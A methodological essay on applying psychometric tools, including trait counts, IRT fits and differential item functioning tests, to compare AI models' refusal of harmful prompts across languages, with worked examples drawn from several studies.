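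Scores alone cannot show whether a shift between languages comes from the model or the test. The model may have seen too little Swahili to recognise a threat, or the translator may have softened the threat. Native speakers can compare the translated prompts with the originals, and people who read Swahili can rescore a sample of the answers to check the judge. Researchers can also look for answers that are safe only because the model did not understand the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues removed such answers from the Grok results, along with those blocked by the provider, the harmful-response rate in Javanese rose from 15.4% to 16.1%. This was still well below the 22.3% in English, so incomprehension explains very little of that gap.

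As Sühr and colleagues stress in their later paper, AI models also allow experiments that would be impractical with people. For example, researchers could translate the Swahili prompts back into English and give them to the same models. If the models gave more harmful answers to the back-translated prompts than to the original English ones, the Swahili wording would be a likely cause. If they didn't, the models or the judge would become more likely causes, although the second translation might have restored what the first one lost. Each of these checks deals with one possible fault, so attributing the remaining shift to the models means assuming that no other fault affects the whole test.

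### Few test-takers, many of them related

Educational tests are often tried out on thousands of people. Safety studies have far fewer test-takers, and many are closely related. Zhang and colleagues tested 61 configurations, but these came from only 16 base models, each run at up to four levels of randomness in word choice. Configurations of the same model differed by an average of 0.044 on the trait scale, while configurations of different models differed by 0.465 even when their harmful-response rates were within one percentage point of each other.

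For most questions about models in general, the sample size is therefore closer to 16 than to 61. For example, 22 of the 61 configurations, or 36%, were at their worst in English. If all 61 were independent, the 95% interval around that share would run from about 25% to 49%. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with one configuration per model and found 6 of 16, or 37.5%, with an interval from about 18% to 61%. They present the similar shares as a sign of robustness, but removing near-copies could hardly have changed the result. Even 16 overstates the number of independent models, because models from one developer tend to behave alike. Of the 22 configurations that were at their worst in English, 16 are versions of four Grok models and four are versions of a single DeepSeek model.

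Larger collections of models have the same weakness. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analysed 1,000 models from a public leaderboard on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, and found that they represented 50 combinations of model family and size. It estimated the difficulty of each question separately from two random halves of the models, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.992. This suggests that chance error is small, but it is weaker evidence that the estimates would hold for a new model family, because both halves must have contained relatives of the same models. It is also unclear which population such a sample should represent, since new models keep replacing old ones.

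Dividing the models into groups makes the samples smaller still. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, compared developers rather than languages, using 81 models from a public safety leaderboard. Only OpenAI, with 21 models, and Anthropic, with 11, met their minimum of eight. They warn that models from one developer share training methods and are "not independent examinees", which could exaggerate differences between developers. They also did not estimate separate prompt parameters for each developer, because nobody has established that such small, related groups are enough. On this point they cite Preston Botter's *Large language model benchmarks as measurement systems* (2026), which treats the question as open. Comparing languages has one advantage over comparing developers, since every model can appear in every group.

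Estimates of discrimination are especially unreliable in small samples. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, picked the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half and checked them in the other. These prompts kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench, a similar set. Some decline was inevitable, because the highest estimates are partly high by chance. But a researcher who picked the most discriminating prompts in English and then found them weaker in Swahili could easily mistake such a decline for a failure of metric invariance.

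The usual remedy is a prior, an assumption about plausible values that pulls extreme estimates towards the middle. With priors, the retained shares rose to 68% and 76%. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation methods under 18,000 simulated conditions. Classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Methods that scale better could give unreliable rankings and unreliable estimates for prompts when there were few models or when the models' traits did not follow a normal distribution. Both conditions are likely in multilingual safety data, where the models are few and cluster by developer.

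### Mostly safe answers

Most current models refuse most of the prompts in these tests. Stewart and colleagues thought four of the leaderboard's datasets might measure refusal. Three of them had average pass rates between 92% and 94%, and only HarmBench, at 67%, had enough variation to analyse. In Zhang and colleagues' data, harmful-response rates ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%, but no configuration outside the Grok family exceeded 11.8%.

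Near the ceiling, each answer provides little information about a model's trait. In the two-parameter model, that information is a² × P × (1 − P), where P is the chance of a safe answer. This is 0.25a² at P = 50% and about 0.05a² at P = 95%, so reaching the same precision takes about five times as many answers at 95% as at 50%, and about thirteen times as many at 98%.

If every model refuses a prompt, its difficulty has no finite estimate, because a lower estimate always fits slightly better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues explain that the same happens to discrimination when a prompt perfectly separates the safe models from the unsafe ones, since a steeper curve always fits better. They dropped prompts on which all the models scored alike, which in a multilingual test could discard the most interesting cases. A prompt that every model refuses in English but some answer in Swahili has clearly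 changed, but nobody can estimate by how much without a finite English difficulty.

### One answer or ten

Language models generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt on one try and comply on the next. If it answers safely 90% of the time, a single answer gives an estimate of that rate of either 0% or 100%, with a standard error of 30 percentage points. Averaging ten answers reduces the standard error to about 9.5 points.

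Zhang and colleagues simulated answers driven by a single known trait and measured how much of the variation the strongest common pattern explained. It explained 24% with one answer per prompt, 73% with ten, and over 85% with thirty. The trait was equally strong throughout, and only the random noise changed. A researcher with only one answer per prompt might wrongly conclude that the prompts have little in common.

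This noise can also differ between languages. In Javanese, Bengali and Swahili, models more often refused a prompt on some tries but not others. If each prompt is tried only once, prompts in those languages could appear less strongly related to the trait than prompts in English, which would look like a failure of metric invariance. The two-parameter model allows for randomness in each answer, so single answers do not bias its estimates in the same way, but they do make them less precise.

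Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instead collected one answer per prompt with the randomness setting at zero, so that the model nearly always takes its most likely next word. This requires fewer model runs and removes most of the noise, but it can hide real differences. A model that refuses 55% of the time in ordinary use and one that refuses 95% may both count as refusing.

Collecting more answers from the same model does not replace testing more models. When Zhang and colleagues estimated prompt difficulty from separate batches of answers, the estimates correlated at about 0.975. Ten answers per prompt were evidently enough to estimate reliably how hard the prompts are for these 16 models, but different prompts might be hard for models from other developers.

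## Whether refusing harmful requests is one attribute

The two-parameter model assumes that a single trait explains all of an AI model's answers. If a test measures several attributes instead, its score combines them, and the mix can change with the language even when the prompts stay the same.

About a quarter of the prompts in HarmBench ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. A model passes if it declines or if it never memorised the text. Suppose it passes 60 of the 100 copyright prompts in English and all 100 in Swahili, because it can't recite the texts when the request is in Swahili. HarmBench has about 400 prompts, so this alone makes the model's overall score 10 percentage points higher in Swahili, although it is no more inclined to decline dangerous requests. Researchers therefore need to know how many traits the prompts reflect, and whether the number is the same in every language,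 before they compare prompt difficulties or average scores.

### Counting traits

Most methods start from the correlations between prompts, which show whether models that answer one prompt safely also tend to answer another safely. If one trait drives the answers, models differ mainly in how safe they are overall. If two traits do, some models also do better on one group of prompts while others do better on another. Each of these patterns has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the variation in the answers the pattern accounts for.

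A common rule treats a test as measuring one trait if the first eigenvalue is more than three times the second. To see how strict this is, imagine a long test in which half the prompts reflect one trait and half reflect another, all equally strongly. Both traits have a standard deviation of 1, and they correlate at r. Overall safety is the sum of the two traits, which has a variance of 2 + 2r. The further pattern is the difference between them, with a variance of 2 − 2r. The ratio of the two eigenvalues is therefore about

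(1 + r) / (1 − r)

If the traits correlate at 0.5, the ratio is 3. A test of two traits passes the rule whenever they correlate more strongly than 0.5.

Parallel analysis compares each eigenvalue with those of random data of the same size and keeps only the ones that are larger. Researchers can also hide some of the answers, fit models with different numbers of traits to the rest, and see which model predicts the hidden answers best. An extra trait nearly always improves the fit to the visible answers, but it should improve predictions of the hidden ones only if it captures something real. Exploratory models let every prompt depend on every trait, while confirmatory models assign each prompt to a trait in advance.

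### One dominant trait in MultiJail

In MultiJail, Zhang and colleagues found that the first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second. They concluded that safety is mainly one trait, so a model that refuses one kind of harmful request generally refuses the others. By the formula above, two equally large groups of prompts, each measuring a different trait, would produce the same ratio if the traits correlated at 0.76. The result is good evidence against unrelated traits, but it can't rule out two closely related ones.

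They also cite a Kaiser-Meyer-Olkin (KMO) value of 0.942 out of 1. This index is high when items have enough in common to make factor analysis worthwhile. Two tight clusters of prompts could also produce a high value, so it is weak evidence about the number of traits.

A more telling check is the correlation between prompts that remains after accounting for the single trait. It averaged 0.027 for prompts in the same harm category and 0.004 for prompts in different categories, well below the usual threshold for concern of 0.2. The harm categories therefore don't seem to form strong traits of their own. But the ranking of categories by difficulty was only moderately consistent across models (0.465 on a scale from 0 to 1). With a single trait and equally discriminating categories, it should have been nearly the same for every model. Differences in discrimination could explain some of the inconsistency,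 but so could further traits.

On XSafety, another multilingual set of harmful prompts, the ratio was only 3.31, which Zhang and colleagues call borderline. They made one pass through XSafety instead of ten, and having a single answer per prompt can make a common trait harder to detect. XSafety also covers a wider range of behaviour, including goal hijacking, in which a prompt is designed to make the model abandon its instructions. Either difference could explain the lower ratio.

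### The HarmBench audit

Stewart and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about HarmBench. Two judge models had rated each answer from their 81 leaderboard models on a five-point scale, and an answer passed only if both gave it a perfect score. Of the 398 usable prompts, 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 place the request in a longer scenario, and 100 ask for copyrighted text.

They repeatedly hid a fifth of the answers, had the statistical model predict them, and scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the answer that occurred. Lower is better. Always predicting the average pass rate, 67%, would give a log-loss of about 0.63.

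| Statistical model | Traits | Log-loss on hidden answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 |
| One-parameter (equal discriminations) | 1 | 0.330 |
| Three-parameter (adds a minimum chance of passing) | 1 | 0.322 |
| Two-parameter, exploratory | 2 | 0.287 |
| Two-parameter, exploratory | 3 to 10 | 0.282–0.285 |
| One-parameter, one trait per type of request | 3 | 0.263 |
| Two-parameter, one trait per type of request | 3 | 0.258 |
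| Two-parameter, one trait per harm topic | 7 | 0.255 |

The best one-trait model gave the correct answer a geometric mean probability of 72%, and the three-trait model gave it 77%. The three-trait model predicted better in all five splits of the data. A seven-trait model predicted only slightly better than the three-trait model, so the audit rejects the one-trait model but doesn't establish how many traits there are.

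The 0.470 for the one-trait, two-parameter model looks like a fitting failure. The one-parameter model is a special case of it, so the two-parameter model should fit the training answers at least as well. Judging by the paper's fit statistics, it fit them much worse, with a log-loss of about 0.47 against 0.31, so the software evidently missed the best solution. The main result doesn't depend on this fit, because the three-trait model also does better than the one-trait model when all prompts are assumed to discriminate equally (0.263 against 0.330).

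Copyright accounts for much of the separation between the traits. The traits for direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, but the copyright trait correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training, which has little to do with whether it recognises a request as harmful.

Stewart and colleagues then removed the copyright prompts and compared a one-trait model with a two-trait model, which had one trait for direct requests and one for contextual requests. Two traits still predicted better in every split, but the log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278, a gain of about one percentage point in probability. The one-trait model was again the two-parameter version, and if the software fitted it poorly again, part of the gain would be an artefact. They write that the result does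 not establish two distinct attributes. The case against a single trait is therefore strong for HarmBench as a whole but much weaker for its dangerous requests alone.

The audit also shows how a blended score can make individual prompts look biased. Suppose one developer's models are stricter about copyright and another's are stricter about dangerous requests. Two models with the same blended score would then differ on both kinds of prompt, and many prompts would seem to favour one developer. Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models that had similar estimated trait levels. When they matched models on the blended score, 13 prompts differed significantly between the developers, but only one did when they matched models separately within each of the three types of request.

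This fits the idea that the blend caused most of the flags but doesn't prove it. The estimates for each type of request come from the same prompts that the comparison tests, so they can absorb real differences between developers. Comparisons between languages could also produce misleading flags. If copyright prompts became easier to pass in Swahili, a test that matched models on their overall score could flag those prompts as badly translated when the translation was fine.

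### Why the two studies disagree

Unlike the prompts Stewart and colleagues used, MultiJail consists largely of short, direct questions, so Zhang and colleagues could test whether harm topics separate but had little chance of finding a split between types of request. The two studies roughly agree on topics. When Stewart and colleagues gave each harm topic its own trait, the traits for topics other than copyright mostly correlated at between 0.65 and 0.85.

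They also used different criteria. In HarmBench, the traits measured by direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785. A long test with equal numbers of each would have an eigenvalue ratio of about 8, and Zhang and colleagues would have accepted it as measuring one trait. The traits measured by direct and copyright prompts correlate at 0.451, so the same kind of test would have a ratio of 2.6 and fail their criterion.

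Other criteria can err in the opposite direction. Stewart and colleagues found several eigenvalues above those of random data, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that such comparisons count too many traits when there are far fewer models than prompts. In their own data, one such comparison allowed up to 22 traits. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, the strongest pattern explained more than 40% of the variance, the preset threshold, but parallel analysis of the ranked scores retained no factors. The audit therefore did not infer a general safety trait.

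Accurate predictions can also fail to show whether a benchmark measures one trait. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted a one-trait model to each of six safety benchmarks and considered its assumptions reasonable, partly because it reproduced the prompts' average pass rates. A model with a separate difficulty for every prompt can reproduce those averages however many traits the prompts measure. They acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait, since an AI model can resist direct requests and still follow harmful instructions hidden in material it reads (prompt injection).

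The choice of models may matter as much as the criterion. Most models in the MultiJail study scored close to the ceiling, while the eight Grok configurations that answer without reasoning first gave harmful answers to 35.4% of the English prompts. The strongest pattern in such data could be that Grok complies where the others refuse, which would produce a large first eigenvalue and hide finer differences. Repeating the analysis without Grok would test this. The leaderboard models varied much more, with average HarmBench pass rates of 78% for closed models and 51% for open ones, so a second trait would have been easier to detect.

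### Several benchmarks together

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate trait for each of eight benchmarks, then factor-analysed the estimates for the 134 models with complete scores to look for traits that span benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three 77%. For comparison, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance in ten capability benchmarks across 156 models.

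| Factor | Benchmarks | How they score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | A language model as judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A trained similarity model or classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A search for set phrases |

Models' scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, both sets of harmful requests, correlate at 0.89, which suggests that the two benchmarks measure largely the same thing. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and models that do well on it tend to do badly on the other two. All three benchmarks may therefore measure one trait, a general readiness to refuse.

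Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted statistical models directly to the individual answers and used them to predict the answers of AI models left out of the fit. Adding a second trait improved the predictions a great deal, a third about half as much, and a fourth much less. The researchers consider at least two traits well established and the third less certain.

The table suggests another explanation, because the three factors line up with how the benchmarks score answers. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct harmful requests, but AdvBench falls into the same group as a health benchmark that also relies on matching phrases. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. Whether two benchmarks both used a language-model judge was a better predictor of how similarly they ranked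 53 models than whether they claimed to measure the same concept.

Desai and colleagues also found that refusal benchmarks often correlated weakly with each other, but their item-level results fit a single trait better. They scored predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Giving each benchmark in a pair its own trait, instead of a shared one, raised this chance by only 0.021 for pairs of refusal benchmarks, compared with 0.012 for pairs of capability benchmarks that target the same concept. The largest gain, 0.062, came from pairing a refusal benchmark with one that tests for over-refusal. But a shared-trait model of this kind can't represent two tests whose scores move in opposite directions unless researchers reverse the scoring of one, and the paper mentions doing so only for privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks.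 The 0.062 gain may therefore reflect two ends of one trait, as in the analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues.

The judge may also contribute to the copyright trait in HarmBench. Xinran Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, reworded a judge's instructions and found that harmful-response rates changed by up to 39.6 percentage points for copyright prompts and not at all for harassment. Stewart and colleagues used different judges, so the effect may differ in size in their results. But if a judge is inconsistent about one kind of prompt in only one language, the results for that language could show an apparent extra trait.

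### No test in each language separately

To test configural invariance, researchers must examine the pattern of traits within each language. For example, one of the two survey analyses in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) fitted a four-trait model separately in each country, kept only the countries where the model fitted well enough, and then tested those countries together for metric and scalar invariance.

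Nobody appears to have done this for refusal. Zhang and colleagues report one factor analysis for all of MultiJail, but a structure that holds across ten languages combined could still fail in one of them. Stewart and colleagues analysed English prompts. Spagliardi and colleagues used only the English version of a multilingual benchmark, and Desai and colleagues excluded benchmarks whose prompts did not use English or Latin characters. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that their methods would need separate calibration and validation in each new setting, including low-resource languages.

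The closest existing work measures ability rather than refusal. Dhar and colleagues analysed translated arithmetic problems separately in each language. Between languages, the problems' difficulty rankings correlated at about 0.5 on average, but their discrimination rankings correlated at only about 0.1. A problem that separates strong language models from weak ones in one language may therefore barely do so in another. Random error is unlikely to explain all of this instability, because estimates from two halves of the language models agreed well within a language. However, all of the statistical models assumed a single trait in each language, so comparing them can't show whether some languages need two.

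The evidence on whether refusal is one attribute is only indirect. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, report that language models represent refusal internally in much the same way across languages. This makes a common structure more plausible but does not show that scored answers follow it. Zhang and colleagues provide evidence that points the other way. They examined how much harder or easier each prompt was in each language than their model predicted from the prompt and the language alone. One of the two main patterns in these deviations loosely separated Chinese, Arabic and Italian from Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. A second trait that matters only in some languages could cause this, but so could poorer translations.

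Zhang and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could analyse each language separately, but the small number of models would make this difficult. With 16 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.8 between two groups of prompts has a 95% interval from about 0.50 to 0.93. By the formula above, that range corresponds to eigenvalue ratios from about 3 to more than 25, so the data could hardly show whether refusal in a given language reflects one trait or two.

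## Finding prompts that behave differently across languages

If one trait explains the answers reasonably well, researchers can then test the prompts one at a time. Suppose models answer a certain prompt safely 90% of the time in English and 75% of the time in Swahili. The translation may have changed the prompt, or the models may be less cautious in Swahili on every prompt, in which case this one is not unusual. *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) separates impact, the raw difference between two groups on an item, from differential item functioning (DIF), the difference that remains between test-takers with the same trait level.

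To detect DIF, researchers match test-takers on the trait being measured, then compare their answers to each prompt. They can't observe the trait, so they often match on the total score. If a model answers 280 of the 315 MultiJail prompts safely in English but only 260 in Swahili, researchers compare its Swahili answers with the English answers of models that scored about 260 in English. This method can't detect a shift that affects every prompt equally, because the shift lowers the total score too. DIF tests can only find prompts that changed more or less than the others.

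DIF can be uniform or non-uniform. In the two-parameter model, the log-odds of a safe answer (the logarithm of its chance divided by the chance of a harmful one) are a(θ − b). *State of the psychometric methods* explains that DIF is uniform when an item's difficulty b differs between groups, so that one group does worse at every trait level θ. If the discrimination a is the same in both groups, the gap in log-odds is the same for all models. DIF is non-uniform when a differs, as in the earlier example where halving a made the safe model do worse and the unsafe one do better. Uniform DIF violates scalar invariance, and non-uniform DIF violates metric invariance.

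### Mantel-Haenszel

Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published the simplest common method in 1959 for studies of disease, and the Educational Testing Service (ETS) later adopted it to screen test items. It needs only each test-taker's group, total score and answer to the item. The analyst sorts the test-takers into bands by total score and compares the two groups' answers to the item within each band.

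Here is an invented example for one prompt, with two bands and 20 models in each cell.

| Band by total score | Safe in English | Safe in the other language | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 3.00 |
| High | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 3.86 |

In the low band, the odds of a safe answer are 10 to 10 in English and 5 to 15 in the other language, so the English odds are three times as high. Mantel and Haenszel combine the bands into one common odds ratio:

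common odds ratio = Σ(A × D / T) / Σ(B × C / T)

In each band, A and B are the numbers of safe and harmful answers in English, C and D are the corresponding counts in the other language, and T is the total number of answers. The low band adds 10 × 15 / 40 = 3.75 to the numerator (the sum of A × D / T) and 10 × 5 / 40 = 1.25 to the denominator (the sum of B × C / T). The high band adds 18 × 6 / 40 = 2.70 and 2 × 14 / 40 = 0.70. The common odds ratio is 6.45 / 1.95 = 3.31, where 1 would mean no DIF.

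ETS converts this number to its delta scale by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35. The result here is −2.81, and the minus sign means that the prompt is harder to answer safely in the other language. ETS treats absolute values below 1 as negligible and those of 1.5 or more as large, so this is a large effect. Dorans and Holland describe a companion method, standardisation, which expresses the same difference in percentage points. The safe rate falls by 25 points in the low band and 20 in the high band, or 22.5 on average.

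The method also gives a significance test. With the usual correction for small counts, the chi-square is 3.96, just above the 3.84 needed at the 5% level.

The main weakness of the Mantel-Haenszel method is that it can miss non-uniform DIF, where the difference between languages varies across bands. If the two entries in the low band were swapped, 5 of 20 models would be safe in English and 10 of 20 in the other language. The prompt would then behave very differently across languages in both bands, but in opposite directions. These differences would nearly cancel, giving a common odds ratio of 0.89 and a delta of 0.28, which ETS would call negligible.

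Mantel-Haenszel also assumes that the two groups are independent, but in multilingual tests both groups contain the same models. Suppose the same 20 models make up each band in both languages. The table doesn't show which models changed their answers. If every model that is safe in the other language is also safe in English, nine models got worse and none got better. A split at least that lopsided would arise by chance 0.4% of the time. If the overlap is as small as the counts allow, 16 models got worse and 7 got better, which would happen by chance 9% of the time. The standard test returns 3.96 in both cases. A paired analysis, which follows each model from one language to the other, would distinguish the two cases.

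A model's answers to a prompt probably tend to agree across languages, so treating them as independent makes the test too conservative. Including models that are nearly identical has the opposite effect. Nobody can say in general which error is larger.

### Logistic regression and Lord's chi-square

Logistic regression takes the same input but uses the total score directly instead of cutting it into bands. *A Comparative Study of the Bias Correction Methods for Differential Item Functioning* sets out the usual three models for a single item:

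1. log-odds = β₁ + β₂ × score
2. log-odds = β₁ + β₂ × score + β₃ × language
3. log-odds = β₁ + β₂ × score + β₃ × language + β₄ × score × language

The variable "language" is 0 for one language and 1 for the other. If the second model fits significantly better than the first, the item has uniform DIF. If the third fits significantly better than the second, the effect of language depends on the score, and the DIF is non-uniform. Each comparison gives a chi-square statistic with one degree of freedom, so the 5% critical value is again 3.84.

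On the original table, logistic regression gives a chi-square of 5.25 for uniform DIF and 0.05 for non-uniform DIF. After the swap in the low band, the values are 0.06 and 5.24, so logistic regression detects the non-uniform DIF that Mantel-Haenszel misses.

It still assumes independent answers, and it treats the total score as an exact measure of the trait. Its estimates also become biased when one of the two outcomes is rare, as harmful answers are for most current models. *A Comparative Study* set out to correct this bias.

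Lord's chi-square, named after the psychometrician Frederic Lord, compares the item's parameters instead of the answers. The analyst fits an IRT model in each language separately, puts the two sets of estimates on a common scale, and asks whether an item's discrimination and difficulty differ by more than their standard errors allow. If the errors in the two differences are uncorrelated, the statistic is

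χ² = (difference in a / its standard error)² + (difference in b / its standard error)²

Suppose a prompt's discrimination is 0.4 lower in Swahili (standard error 0.30) and its difficulty is 0.6 higher (standard error 0.25). Then χ² = 1.78 + 5.76 = 7.54, which exceeds the 5% limit of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom. The full version also accounts for the correlation between the errors.

A single value covers both kinds of DIF, so an analyst has to look at the two parts to see which kind is present. The method also needs enough test-takers to estimate discriminations well, which safety studies seldom have. And it depends on the common scale, which is usually set using anchor prompts that the analyst assumes behave alike in both languages.

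### When to believe a flag

Comparing English with nine other languages on MultiJail's 315 prompts takes 315 × 9 = 2,835 tests. At the 5% level, about 142 of these would flag a prompt even if no prompt had any DIF. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* likewise notes that when only about 5% of exam items show DIF, a sizeable proportion of the flags may be false.

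The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false flags among all flags. It sorts the p-values (the chance of a result at least as extreme if the item had no DIF) from smallest to largest. It then flags every item up to the last one whose p-value is no larger than 0.05 × k / m, where k is its position in the order and m is the number of tests. With 187 items, this limit is about 0.0003 if only one item is flagged and 0.024 if 90 are. The invented prompt above has a p-value of 0.047, so in a test of 315 prompts it would be flagged only if nearly all the others were too, even though its delta is almost twice ETS's limit for a large effect.

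Conversely, a large enough sample makes even a trivial shift statistically significant, as in the French survey. *An Adjustment for Sample Size in DIF Analysis* proposes removing this dependence on sample size by rescaling the standard errors to a fixed sample of 100.

ETS instead combines the two criteria. An item falls in class C, the category for large DIF, if its absolute delta is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. The invented prompt would fail because, with only 40 models per language, its delta has a standard error of about 1.27. The 95% interval runs from −5.3 to −0.3, so the true effect could be negligible. If the proportions stayed the same, about 55 models per language would be enough for class C, but an observed delta just above 1.5 would require roughly 700. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that this rule often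 misses DIF even in large samples. With the 16 base models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the rule could confirm only extremely large effects.

Even a large and well-established DIF effect doesn't prove that an item is biased. *Performance differences with and without differential item functioning* treats DIF as necessary but not sufficient for bias, because bias is an explanation for the difference, which the statistic only measures. A translated prompt might show DIF because of a mistranslation, a cultural reference or the judge.

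### Translated tests of ability in AI models

Dhar and colleagues ran the most thorough DIF study of translated AI benchmarks. They used the arithmetic problems in 11 languages from a benchmark called MGSM, and 400 exam questions in seven languages from Global MMLU, which covers six subject areas. They tested roughly 100 openly available, instruction-tuned models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and collected 568,900 answers, each scored as right or wrong.

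For the DIF test, they fitted a one-parameter model in each language, which let difficulty vary by item but held discrimination equal. They used the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages as anchors. They then tested whether each remaining item was harder or easier than in English, and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Tested items with DIF, average over languages | 48.3% | 31.8% |
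| Language with the fewest | 34% | 21% (Spanish) |
| Language with the most | 63% (Swahili and Telugu) | 69% (Swahili) |
| Average size of the difficulty shift | 1.14 | 1.50 |
| Agreement on difficulty (Kendall's W) | 0.54 | 0.51 to 0.66 |
| Agreement on discrimination (Kendall's W) | 0.185 | 0.13 to 0.32 |

Swahili has a large influence on the Global MMLU average; the mean of the other five languages is 24%. The percentages also exclude the anchors, which were chosen for their stability. MGSM had 63 anchors and 187 tested items, so 48.3% of the tested items is about 90 problems, or 36% of the whole benchmark.

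The shifts are large as well as statistically significant. Averaged over both benchmarks, they change the chance of a correct answer at the item's own difficulty level by about 22 percentage points, and by about 38 points among the flagged items. On the ETS scale, a shift of 1.14 would be a delta of about 2.7. Chance inflates these averages somewhat, because even an item with no DIF will show some shift in one direction or the other. With about 100 models, chance alone would produce an average shift of at least 0.2.

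MGSM has more flagged items but smaller shifts, so the share of flagged items is a poor measure of the size of a problem. A similar mismatch appears within Global MMLU. Dhar and colleagues conclude that science questions carry over better than others, because their difficulty rankings agree more closely across languages (a W of 0.65 against 0.56). Yet science, technology and mathematics had the highest share of flagged items (45.1%), and the humanities had the lowest (23.5%). This is probably because an item's difficulty can be estimated more precisely when the models split more evenly on it, which makes a shift of the same size more likely to be significant.

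Kendall's W measures how well several rankings agree, with 1 for identical rankings. Unrelated rankings average one divided by the number of rankings, which is 0.09 for 11 languages and 0.14 for seven. The 0.54 for difficulty on MGSM therefore reflects moderate agreement, while the 0.185 for discrimination is only a little above chance. European languages don't account for the agreement on difficulty. When Dhar and colleagues removed all the Indo-European languages, W rose slightly, to 0.56.

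Scalar invariance requires every item to keep the same difficulty across languages, and a large minority of the items clearly didn't. Metric invariance is also doubtful, but Dhar and colleagues could not test it formally because they found no set of items with stable discriminations to serve as anchors.

Metric invariance very probably fails on MGSM, because item discriminations differ within a language and their rankings agree little between languages. Low agreement alone would not be enough evidence, since if all items discriminated equally in every language, metric invariance would hold perfectly and the rankings would be noise. But when Dhar and colleagues estimated the discriminations from two separate halves of the models, the estimates correlated at 0.61, which implies a reliability of about 0.76 for estimates from all the models. Correcting for unreliability would raise the average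 correlation between languages only from 0.10 to about 0.14. Human surveys usually show a milder pattern, with equal loadings and unequal intercepts.

This also casts some doubt on the DIF rates. The one-parameter model cannot represent a difference in discrimination, so such a difference can show up as a shift in difficulty. The two-parameter model fitted better for every language and subject. Some of the items that Dhar and colleagues flagged may therefore differ across languages mainly in how sharply they separate strong language models from weak ones. Many of the language models may also be related to one another, which would make the standard errors too small.

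Differences in how items behave across languages seem to have little effect on how models rank. Dhar and colleagues selected the half of the MGSM items that were most informative in one language, used them to rank new models in another language, and compared the result with the ranking from the full benchmark. The two rankings typically correlated at about 0.95, close to the 0.96 for a random half of the items. Many item-level shifts evidently cancel out in the total score or affect all models alike. A ranking of models within one language can therefore be sound even when average scores can't be soundly compared between languages.

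These rates come from tests of ability and can't be assumed to hold for safety, because a model that doesn't understand a harmful request may look safe, whereas one that doesn't understand an arithmetic problem nearly always gets it wrong. The models were also small, and larger ones may cope better with Swahili and Telugu. But the warning still applies that the same problem, translated for a widely used benchmark, often isn't equally hard in each language.

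### Translated tests for people

Similar shares of items show DIF when people take translated tests. *Identifying the Causes of DIF in Translated Verbal Items* (Allalouf, Hambleton and Sireci, 1999) used the Mantel-Haenszel method to compare the Hebrew and Russian versions of the verbal questions in Israel's university entrance test, and found DIF in 34% of them. The share was 65% among the analogies, which depend heavily on the exact meaning of single words.

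The DIF rate alone doesn't show that the language version caused the flags. *Analysis of Differential Item Functioning in Translated Assessment Instruments* (Budgell, Raju and Quartetti, 1995) examined two short Canadian government tests, one with 15 numerical items and one with 18 reasoning items, using two samples of 1,000 English speakers and two of 1,000 French speakers. When English speakers were compared with French speakers, Lord's chi-square flagged 40% of the numerical items in both pairs of samples, and 44% and 39% of the reasoning items. As a control, the study also compared the two English samples with each other, and the two French samples with each other, and no method flagged any items. The flags therefore came from something that differed between the language groups, either the wording or the people. Researchers could easily run the same control with AI models by splitting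 them at random, giving both halves the English prompts and counting the flags.

Budgell and colleagues had expected fewer flagged items, because a team of translators and a committee of bilingual psychologists had carefully prepared the French version. In the earlier studies they reviewed, the share of flagged items ranged from 1.5% to 64%, and studies with small samples tended to have few flagged items.

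Dhar and colleagues tested about a tenth as many AI models per language as Budgell and colleagues had test-takers, but flagged a similar share of items at a roughly similar significance level. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, the shifts among the AI models would have to be about three times as large to reach significance as often. Part of this difference could be due to similarities between related AI models and to the use of a simple one-parameter statistical model.

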